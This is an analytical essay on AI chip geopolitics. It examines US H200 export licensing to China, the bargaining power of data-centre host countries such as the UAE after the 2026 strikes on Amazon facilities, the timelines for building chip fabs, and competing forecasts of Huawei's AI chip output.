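The Bureau of Industry and Security previously presumed that it would refuse licences for chips of this class. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided they were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.

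An exporter has to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or use up factory capacity needed for American customers. The buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from each shipment there. Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips pass through American customs on their way to China and incur the 25 percent tariff.

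The rule caps sales to China and Macau at half of the American volume, which fits the critics' theory badly. Nvidia would have to supply Chinese companies reliably for years to take customers from Huawei. But the cap depends on American purchases of an ageing chip, so it stops rising when American customers move to newer models. A Chinese company planning several years ahead would still want a domestic supplier.

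Deliveries began very slowly. A Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that Washington had cleared sales to about ten Chinese companies by mid-May, but no chips had arrived because Beijing had told its technology companies to wait. In July Kessler spoke of "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

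By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that it set up its own case-by-case import licences and required companies to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland. Officials reportedly told companies they could import limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prefer Chinese processors for running them.

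BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested, according to US licence records that a House committee released in November (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, and the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

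There are conflicting estimates of how many H200s shipped. Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong, and another said that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). The chips may have stopped in Hong Kong because it is outside the mainland for Chinese import purposes but counts as China under US export law.

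However, Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Kessler had described earlier exports as minimal, so if Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips by that date, it would have received roughly $4,000 for each. That is implausibly little, because H200 servers sold in China for more than $35,000 per chip even before their price rose in 2026. At $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 chips, which fits the reports of 10,000 per company much better. Either the Hong Kong figure is too high or Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sold.

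AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped these shipments, but did not explain why.

The United States partly lifted its ban, but Chinese producers kept most of their protected market because their own government blocked most of the imports. In the hysteresis example, by contrast, the old plant survives competition from imports. Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products. The asking price of an eight-chip H200 server on the mainland roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that export rules allow. The Chinese government's restrictions weaken the case for selling chips to hold back Chinese producers, because Beijing can block the sales whenever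 they seem likely to work.

Beijing may have been so cautious because, as the critics would argue, years of controls had taught it not to rely on American chips. It also had reason to doubt that the supply would last. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, said of advanced chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

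### What would settle the dispute

The H200 rule could have been a good test of whether the ban was propping up Huawei and SMIC, but too few chips reached Chinese companies. If several hundred thousand had arrived, and Huawei had then lost orders and SMIC had postponed new plants, that would have been strong evidence that the ban was helping them.

Chinese fabs' order books would help show whether supply or demand limits their output. If the fabs run at full capacity, with customers waiting and prices high, and output still grows slowly, then tools and memory are the limit. Production lines that sit idle whenever Nvidia's chips are available would suggest a lack of customers. The tripled server price suggests a shortage of supply, which supports Blablová and Rahman's view, but the report of it comes from one unnamed person, and the price may partly reflect a preference for Nvidia's software.

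A more convincing test would compare products that China subsidised to a similar degree but that the United States treated differently. American companies can still sell some kinds of chipmaking tools to China but not others. If Chinese toolmakers gained market share much faster after 2022 in the banned categories, the controls probably caused a good part of the gain. Similar gains in both would suggest that China's industrial policy caused them. Researchers would have to allow for Washington's choice to ban the tools that Chinese companies found hardest to make, which would hide some of the controls' effect.

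Even a clear answer wouldn't settle whether to sell the chips, because the benefits and harms of a ban come at different times. Blablová and Rahman expect China to remain at a substantial disadvantage in scaling AI until at least 2030. Someone who thinks the most consequential AI systems will arrive before then could accept everything Huang says about Chinese industry and still support the ban.

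## The view that host countries gain the power

A country that makes no chips can still send inspectors into a data centre, tax its operator or order the electricity company to disconnect it, and the owner can't move the building to another country. On this view, power over AI shifts towards the countries that host the hardware, even if other countries design and make it.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a government can regulate and bargain more easily with a company that has sunk capital in its territory than with one that serves it from abroad. The government can require a cloud provider to take local partners, keep certain data in the country and share technical knowledge. They also expect taxes on data centres to matter more over time. If AI shifts income from wages to company profits, a country that hosts none of the industry could lose tax revenue and gain nothing in return.

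Proponents of this view compare hosts with the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They think a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of world compute could do real damage if it could credibly take that capacity offline. Countries can stockpile oil for such an emergency, but not AI services. Unlike an oil exporter, though, which already has the oil, a data-centre host has to import the chips it would be threatening to switch off.

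Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states could use this leverage against the United States in a diplomatic dispute, and that the cost of relocating would make the dependence hard to reverse. Even close allies may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. Brookings compares the risk with the concentration of advanced chipmaking in Taiwan. It doesn't expect data centres to become that concentrated, but thinks the United States could end up with new commitments to defend them. The paper, the first from a nine-month project, doesn't estimate how likely these risks are. Its reasoning about sunk investment comes from a much older literature on oil and mining.

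### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, an American scholar of multinational companies, described the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, set out how it works:

1. Before it invests, a company can choose between several countries, and it often has skills that the host lacks. The host has to offer good terms.
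2. The company builds its mine or plant. Its money is now tied to the site, and the host can treat the investment as a hostage.
3. The host comes to see the deal as a bad one, especially if profits are higher than anyone expected and flow abroad. Local firms may also have learned enough to take over.
4. The host demands more. It may raise taxes, add conditions or, in the extreme case, seize the plant.

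The theory seemed to explain why so many developing countries nationalised foreign mines and oil operations in the 1970s. But even then companies could protect themselves. When Chile nationalised the copper mines of two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda, Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country and recovered nearly the full value of its investment, while Anaconda had no allies in Chile and received nothing.

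Outside natural resources, the evidence for the theory is much weaker. Eden and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Stephen Kobrin, which found that bargains with manufacturers generally did not turn against the companies, particularly in high technology. In Mexico, the government's position was strongest when foreign carmakers first wanted to enter. The carmakers gained power afterwards, as they built ties with local firms and promised more technology. A company that keeps bringing in things the host can't make can threaten to withhold the next delivery.

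A data centre's hall and power connection are like a mine in this respect, but its chips are more like the carmakers' technology.

### The bargain applied to Abu Dhabi

Suppose an American company is choosing between Texas and Abu Dhabi for a 100-megawatt data centre that it will own outright. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that, before the war described below, the Abu Dhabi site would be worth 3.5 percent more over its life, or about $350 million on a $10 billion data centre. So before construction, the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) could ask for up to about that much in extra payments before Texas became the better choice.

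Once the data centre is running, leaving costs far more. At the American costs used earlier, a replacement hall would cost about $1.4 billion, and the company would lose up to $400 million in revenue during two idle months while it moved. The government could therefore take up to $1.8 billion, about five times as much as before, without giving the company a financial reason to leave. A company that decided to leave anyway would have to keep paying the government during the roughly two years it takes to build a new hall.

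A government that behaved like this would scare off other investors. Investment treaties can also let a foreign company claim compensation from a host that breaks its promises, but money awarded years later doesn't help a developer whose training run has stopped.

The largest real project in the Gulf doesn't fit the example well, because much of the plant that can't be moved belongs to the host's side. The UAE–US AI Campus, planned at 5 gigawatts, is a project of G42, an AI company that the UAE's national security adviser controls. Khazna, a G42 company, is developing the data halls, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. If a dispute emptied the halls, G42 would share the loss and the UAE would have surplus electricity. The full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage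 faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

The terms of the deal suggest that the supplier had more bargaining power at the start, as Vernon would have expected. In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It also agreed to invest in American data centres built by Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. That money will be as hard to withdraw from the United States as an American company's data hall would be to move out of Abu Dhabi, so each side holds assets that belong to the other.

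### Which countries host AI chips

Few countries could try any of this when Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted them for *Compute North vs. Compute South*. They used the websites of six large cloud providers, three American and three Chinese, to list every cloud region (a group of connected data centres near one city) as of October 2023. They then checked whether customers in each region could rent Nvidia's H100, the A100 or the older V100, which dates from 2017.

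| Best chips for rent, October 2023 | Countries and territories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A100 or H100, suited to training models ("Compute North") | 17 | United States, China, Japan, India, Netherlands |
| V100 only, better suited to running them ("Compute South") | 13 | Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Brazil, Switzerland, Taiwan |
| Cloud regions but none of these chips | 9 | UAE, Bahrain, Qatar, Norway |
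| No cloud region from these providers | All others | |

China had 27 regions with AI chips, the United States had 22 and all other countries together had 52. Eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands. Taiwan makes almost all of these chips but had only one region, with V100s, so a country can be essential to the industry while hosting very little computing capacity.

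The census counts regions, not chips, so it can't show whether any host has a large enough market share for an OPEC-style threat. It also leaves out private clusters and Google's own AI chips. The census is three years old, which matters most for the Gulf because the UAE had no region with the chips it covers in 2023.

Territory is also only one source of control. A follow-up paper, *AI Compute Sovereignty* by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wú, distinguishes between where a data centre stands, which country its owner comes from and which country's companies supply the chips. An Amazon data centre full of Nvidia chips in Dubai is Emirati by the first measure and American by the other two. The owner's nationality matters legally because American and Chinese laws can compel companies from those countries to hand over data they store abroad.

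### What a host still has to import

A host's chips need replacing within a few years, and hardly any host can make its own. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that hosts will keep depending on foreign chips and networking equipment. They add that a model running in a local data centre falls behind if its developer stops sending updates. Hosts also can't control whether the next chips arrive. The November 2026 rule, for example, added a licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia.

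If world compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, seized data centres would lose their place in the market faster than a seized copper mine does. Suppose a host seized data centres with 5 percent of world compute and its suppliers then cut it off. Its share would fall to 1.5 percent after one year and below 0.5 percent after two, even if every chip kept working.

Stanford HAI surveyed the "sovereign" packages that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments. It found that they increase local control over data and hardware, but often rearrange the dependence on foreign suppliers instead of ending it. A Brookings (2026) report on AI sovereignty found chokepoints at every level from minerals to skilled people, and recommended that countries spread their dependence across several partners.

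This reply to the host-power view is probably right about expropriation but less convincing about a short crisis. A host can cut the power to a data centre in minutes, whereas a halt in chip deliveries may take a year or more to hurt the host, so it would hardly matter in a dispute that lasts a few weeks.

How much a sudden cut would hurt depends on what the data centre is doing. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates training as hard to move because thousands of chips have to work in step. It rates answering users' requests as somewhat easier to move, and batch analysis that can wait as easiest. Brookings describes training as much less tied to location. The two sources seem to be describing different constraints, since a developer can start a training run far from its users but still needs a very large cluster. If a host shut that cluster down, the developer could resume from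 a saved copy only if it had enough free chips elsewhere.

When new chips arrive, the host keeps some leverage over the supplier if powered sites are scarcer than chips, because it can still charge a good price for its data hall.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In late February 2026 the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, drones damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The trade publication Capacity called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. Brookings reports structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from the fire-suppression systems.

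Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. Fortune (2026) reported that two Pentagon networks do run on the same commercial cloud infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) partly blamed Washington, which had made hosting American data centres a test of loyalty and then used them for military purposes.

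In July, Iran claimed to have hit Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). AWS announced on 15 September that it could not restore the resources and data customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only at one of its UAE sites. AWS spreads each region over several separate sites so that the region can keep running if one fails, but the damage in Bahrain affected more than one, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). In March, AWS had reported damage to only one facility there, so a later attack may have caused some of the loss.

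Most customers of the UAE region had meanwhile moved their operations to other regions, using backups or data they could still access, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). This counts against the idea that hosts hold foreign companies hostage, since most customers were able to leave even though the buildings were lost. But these were general cloud data centres, and neither country offered AI chips in the 2023 census. A developer that lost a gigawatt of AI chips would have much more trouble finding spare capacity.

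The attacks also show that the ease of finding data centres, which is one of the arguments for compute governance, helps enemies as well as regulators. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site of Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. The caption read "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed the location to Reuters, which reported that it had not been public. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

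### Insurance and the two war scenarios

Ordinary commercial insurance often excludes war. The March strikes cost Amazon about $150 million in customer credits that its insurance won't cover, according to Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover, while insurers lowered the maximum they would pay. Shipowners can respond by sending their tankers elsewhere, but an interviewee in Semafor's *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* says that is "not an option with data centers".

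Phillips-Robins and colleagues used their financial model to estimate how the war could affect the UAE's appeal. They stress that good data are scarce and the results very uncertain.

| | Before the war | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | None | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in building costs, excluding IT equipment | None | 10 percent | 20 percent |
| War insurance per year, as a share of capital spending | None | 0.5 percent | 1 percent |
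| Value of a UAE site compared with a US one | 3.5 percent higher | 1.7 percent lower | 7.8 percent lower |

The prolonged war moves the UAE from first to sixth place among the ten countries in the study. An eighteen-month delay alone would move it only to fourth, so insurance and building costs matter a good deal.

The insurance figures may be too low. A 100-megawatt site costs roughly $4.4 billion, so insuring it fully at the wartime price would cost $220 million, compared with $44 million a year in the prolonged scenario. If that price buys one year of cover and lasts, the UAE would do worse than the table suggests. Still, $220 million is only a little more than a month's revenue for a full data centre of this size. An owner with one already running would probably pay or go without insurance, but a company that had not yet built could choose another country.

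### Gulf projects since the strikes

Companies responded differently depending on how much they had already built. Pure Data Centre Group, a London developer, paused all its Middle East investments after a missile or drone damaged one of its facilities, according to Developments Today's *Physical risk is intruding on the AI infrastructure boom*. In March, investors and analysts in Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) expected Europe to gain business. They thought the UAE would stay active but might have to look abroad for sites.

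Work on the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus continued, and by 8 December, about nineteen months after the project was announced, Khazna had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and begun commissioning them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues had estimated 22 months for a typical Emirati project before the war, so any delay to these buildings has been small. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate. OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi in the autumn, and *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) mentions reports that regional funds might join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

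Plans for the other 4 gigawatts have changed more. Six people told Reuters in September that the government was revising the project, and four of them expected a network of sites across the country to replace the single campus of ten square miles. Officials were considering underground halls, with the most sensitive military data inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment to defend against drones. G42 said that work was going ahead as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion or how it would affect costs and timing.

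Spreading the data centres out would make it harder for one attack to disable them all. But smaller, buried sites would be harder for a foreign government to find and inspect, and the UAE would have to pay for air defences that a data centre in Texas doesn't need.

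## How long it takes to rebuild chip production elsewhere

Export controls work only while the country they target can't make equivalent chips. Countries that host data centres likewise depend on their suppliers for as long as they can't make such chips themselves. Since 2020, several chipmakers have tried to build advanced fabs in places that had few or none. They had subsidies, experience and unrestricted access to tools, so their record roughly shows how fast anyone can do this in peacetime. China has been trying to build advanced fabs without that access.

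### Planned and actual dates in the United States and Japan

John VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares several hundred fabs built between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to first production. Japan averaged 584 days, South Korea 620, Taiwan 654 and the United States 736. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. In 2025, Exyte, a German company that builds fabs, reported a wider gap between Taiwan, at about 19 months, and the United States, at about 38.

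VerWey counts from groundbreaking, which leaves out the time a company spends getting permits and finding customers. Five recent projects show how much time these steps can add. The original plans in the table come from the companies' announcements.

| Project | Original plan | Actual or latest date | Cost | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first fab | Announced May 2020, production in 2024 | Volume production since late 2024 | $12 billion planned; the first three fabs later averaged about $22 billion | 20,000 wafers a month planned |
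| TSMC, Arizona, second fab | Production in 2026 | Second half of 2027 | About $22 billion | None yet |
| TSMC, Kumamoto in Japan, first fab | Announced November 2021, production by the end of 2024 | December 2024 | $8.6 billion | 55,000 wafers a month planned, all of older types |
| Intel, Ohio | Announced January 2022, production in 2025 | 2030 or 2031, as of February 2025 | $20 billion for two fabs, later $28 billion | None yet |
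| Micron, New York | Announced October 2022, construction from 2024 | Groundbreaking in January 2026, first output around 2030 | Up to $100 billion over twenty years | None yet |

In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the tools, and it sent technicians from Taiwan. The fab still opened roughly on its original date, and the City of Phoenix describes its yields as comparable to those in Taiwan.

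When TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in December 2022, the target date was 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Commits to $40 Billion Investment of Arizona Fab*. TSMC later postponed it to 2028, then brought it forward in January 2026 because American customers wanted chips sooner, Focus Taiwan reports. The schedule therefore depends on demand as well as on construction speed.

Intel had few outside customers for the chips it hoped to make in Ohio, and it slowed construction there to save money. Permits were not the main obstacle, since it broke ground within eight months of announcing the project. Micron, by contrast, lost years to permits because its New York site includes wetlands and the environmental review ran until late 2025.

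Of the five fabs, TSMC's first in Japan went best. Production began about two years and eight months after construction did, with building crews working around the clock and the Japanese government paying more than a third of the cost. It was also the easiest of the five, because it uses processes that TSMC had run for years in Taiwan. TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto has been delayed from 2027 to 2028, which C.C. Wei blamed partly on local traffic.

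Experience should make later fabs faster to build. New Electronics reported in 2025 that TSMC wanted to cut construction in Arizona to two years. TSMC broke ground on its third fab there in April 2025 and plans to move in the tools in September 2027, nearly two and a half years later (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). On 4 December 2026 it broke ground on a fifth, which has no public production date (GeekRadar, 2026, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*).

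The most useful date may be TSMC's own target for a completely new site. *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) describes a filing for a campus in Brazos County, Texas. The 2031 target gives TSMC more than four years, even though it is an experienced builder with eager customers and six years of practice in the United States. That agrees with Wei's figure of three to five years, though production could start later than planned.

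Building a new fab also does not move its suppliers. According to Geopolitical Monitor, Taiwan's industrial districts offer specialised workers, nearby suppliers and knowledge that nobody has written down. Production in the United States often costs over 25 percent more than in Taiwan, according to a post on SemiWiki. American fabs also depend on China. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reports that China supplies more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials for US chipmakers and has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires.

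### What a finished building still lacks

Tools and equipment account for $14 billion of the $22.6 billion budget for TSMC's Texas fab, and TSMC expects to buy most of them in 2030, a year before production. A government that controls the supply of chipmaking tools can therefore withhold most of a fab's value even after a rival has put up the building.

According to Tom's Hardware, the chipmaker installs lifts and air handling once the structure and its pipes and wiring are complete. It moves in the production tools only after checking that temperature, pressure and humidity stay stable. Installing and tuning a simple tool can take hours, but a fab has hundreds of tools. Engineers then qualify the process by running test wafers until the chips match the design and customers accept them.

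In Arizona these steps took longer than the construction. TSMC finished the first building in 2022 and began installing tools that December, according to Allcom's *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans*. Volume production began about two years later. The second building was complete in 2025, but TSMC scheduled tool installation for the last quarter of 2026. In both cases, an observer relying on satellite photographs of the finished building would have expected production about two years too early.

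Even working fabs don't necessarily add AI chips. TSMC's Arizona site makes 100 million chips a year for Apple, according to AppleInsider. Its first wafers for Nvidia went back to Taiwan for advanced packaging, TrendForce reported in 2025. TSMC's latest $100 billion investment in Arizona includes packaging plants and at least four more fabs (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). Until the packaging plants open, a processor made in the United States needs a Taiwanese plant to join it to Korean memory.

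A rough calculation suggests that for AI, packaging and memory matter more than wafers. A wafer holds about 60 processor dies of the largest size. If two-thirds of them work and each processor uses two, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips do, a wafer yields 20 processors. At the planned 20,000 wafers a month, the first Arizona fab could make the silicon for 4.8 million processors a year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026. One medium-sized fab could in principle supply most of the silicon for a year's Blackwells, if its other customers gave up their share of its output and someone could package the dies. PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)*, an entry in an online database, puts actual output between 10,000 and 30,000 wafers a month, which would be enough for 2.4 million to 7.2 million processors a year.

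### How tool controls limit Chinese fabs

China has money, customers and builders, and its construction times are close to the world average according to VerWey's figures, but it lacks the best printing equipment. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the Dutch government has never let the company ship one to China. SMIC relies on older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres.

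DUV machines can still print fine patterns through multi-patterning, in which the fab prints one layer of a chip in several precisely aligned exposures. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds another chance of a defect. In a report updated in September 2026, Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

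Defects matter most for large chips. If they fall at random, the share of dies without any is

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI supposes that 70 percent of Huawei's phone chips work. These measure 137 square millimetres, which implies D = 0.0026. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 used two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and its 2026 model uses two of about 400. By the formula, that change doubles the yield from 18 to 35 percent. Huawei gives up performance on each chip in return for having more chips to sell.

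Export controls on chipmaking tools have large gaps. The United States claims jurisdiction over foreign tools that contain a chip made with American technology, which covers nearly every supplier outside China. But *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) explains that it exempts companies from Japan, the Netherlands and other allies with their own controls. Those allies still let their companies sell China older DUV machines. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, adds that allied governments often match new American rules six months late or not at all, and Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of equipment. By SemiAnalysis's count, Huawei's spending on chipmaking tools rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

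So the controls have limited which chips China can make more than how many. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below was 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will rise to 80,000 in 2027. They calculate that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for Huawei to make millions of AI dies. Within about five years of Huawei losing access to TSMC, China had rebuilt a version of the capacity it lost, but for a generation of chips that Nvidia replaced in 2022.

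### Stockpiles and the shortage of memory

Chinese production figures up to 2026 overstate what China can make, because many of the parts came from abroad. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei through a front company, Sophgo. Chinese firms also acquired some 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including a rush of shipments in December 2024. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and Korean memory. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the processors Huawei had sold by late 2025.

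Stockpiles can cover a supply gap only temporarily. Huawei made about 500,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI expects the foreign memory stockpiled before the ban to run out in 2026. If it does, 2027 will be the first year that Huawei's output depends mainly on Chinese factories and smugglers.

Memory is now a tighter limit than SMIC's processors. Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by thinning memory dies to a fraction of a millimetre, stacking eight or more of them and connecting the layers with thousands of vertical wires. A single bad layer can ruin the stack. The three established producers still make 97 percent of the world's supply. In early 2026 the leading Chinese producer, CXMT, was making a generation of HBM comparable to what the Korean companies first sold in 2016. It planned to skip a generation, which would leave it three or four years behind.

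In trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM. According to Patel and colleagues, they did not ask for EUV machines or access to TSMC. This is also some evidence that Beijing does not see its fabs as the bottleneck, since it would probably have asked for the machines or TSMC access first if it did. However, negotiators may also leave out requests they expect the other side to refuse.

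CXMT has so far avoided the strictest restrictions. The Biden administration left it off the Entity List in December 2024 after Japan lobbied on behalf of Tokyo Electron, a toolmaker that gets 45 percent of its revenue from China. According to an analysis cited by Grunewald and Akula, CXMT has enough tools to expand HBM production through 2026 or 2027, but will have difficulty doing so after that.

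### Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's future output by following the memory:

1. It takes SemiAnalysis's forecast of how many wafers a month CXMT will devote to HBM: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 a year later, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A smaller producer, XMC, adds a tenth as much.
2. It assigns Huawei 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.
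3. It allows for defective memory and a five-month lag from wafer to finished chip, then divides the usable memory by the amount each chip needs.
4. It converts the chips to H100-equivalents by their speed on paper. Huawei's Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100.

For Nvidia, the model starts from the company's share of world HBM, 52 percent in 2026 and 44 percent afterwards.

Counting every source of memory, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia should make 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output would be just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of the range. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom, which helps Google design and supply its AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei is likely to produce all year.

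If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, even as China's memory shortage eases. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a combined gap of nearly 200-fold. By 2028 CXMT's expansion cuts Nvidia's lead in HBM to 11-fold, but better Nvidia chips widen its lead in computing power per gigabyte to 9-fold, so the combined gap is still about 100-fold.

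The 1 percent figure leaves out about 750,000 chips, half of Huawei's 2026 total, that use a slower kind of memory related to the type in phones. China's CXMT already makes this memory in quantity. Adding these chips to the 240,000 with Chinese HBM gives roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output. The slower-memory chips are less useful for generating long answers, which requires the processor to read its memory constantly, but including them still puts the 2026 figure for Chinese memory alone somewhat above 1 percent.

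Huawei's Chinese competitors would also add to national chip production. If Huawei gets 65 percent of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028, they would get the other 35 percent and might bring the national total to about one and a half times Huawei's output.

### More optimistic forecasts for China

| Forecast | Main assumption | Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median | 1 million chips in 2026, 2 million in 2027 | Under 3 percent in 2026, 1 percent in 2027 |
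| McGuire, aggressive | 2 million chips in 2026, 4 million in 2027 | 4 percent, then 2 percent |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 1.5 million chips in 2026 | Under 4 percent |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | CXMT expands as forecast | About 1 percent in 2028 |
| Epoch AI, mass smuggling | Ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic | About 11 percent in 2028 |
| Epoch AI, optimistic | China's wafers for HBM grow 18-fold from 2026 to 2030 | 12–18 percent of Nvidia's 2028 output, by 2030 |

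The optimistic forecast for 2030 favors Huawei because it compares Huawei's output in 2030 with Nvidia's in 2028. The computing power of all AI chips sold has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. If Nvidia's output grew at that pace from 2028 to 2030, Huawei's share would be 2 to 3 percent. Huawei's share would be higher if Nvidia ran into its own shortages of memory or electricity. The smuggling forecast would require more than $40 billion of contraband memory in a year, which Epoch AI itself calls implausible.

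Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the computing power available to each country rather than one year's production. If Washington enforces strict controls on chips, smuggling and remote access, Rhodium expects the United States to have 12 times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027. By 2030 the ratio would be 17 if China's chip production grows slowly, but only 5 if it grows quickly. The wide range reflects uncertainty about Chinese factories. Even at a ratio of 5, China would be well behind, but a fifth of America's computing power would be enough for several very large training runs.

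Forecasters have often underestimated how many chips Huawei would make. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected 200,000 for the year, but the best later estimate is 800,000, the same as McGuire's aggressive assumption. Patel and colleagues expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to reduce production in 2026, to under a million chips if Huawei got no more foreign memory. Huawei instead redesigned half its chips to use slower memory, and output probably rose. Estimates differ even for the current year. Grunewald and Akula thought Chinese HBM would be enough for 600,000 chips in 2026, more than twice what Epoch AI expects.

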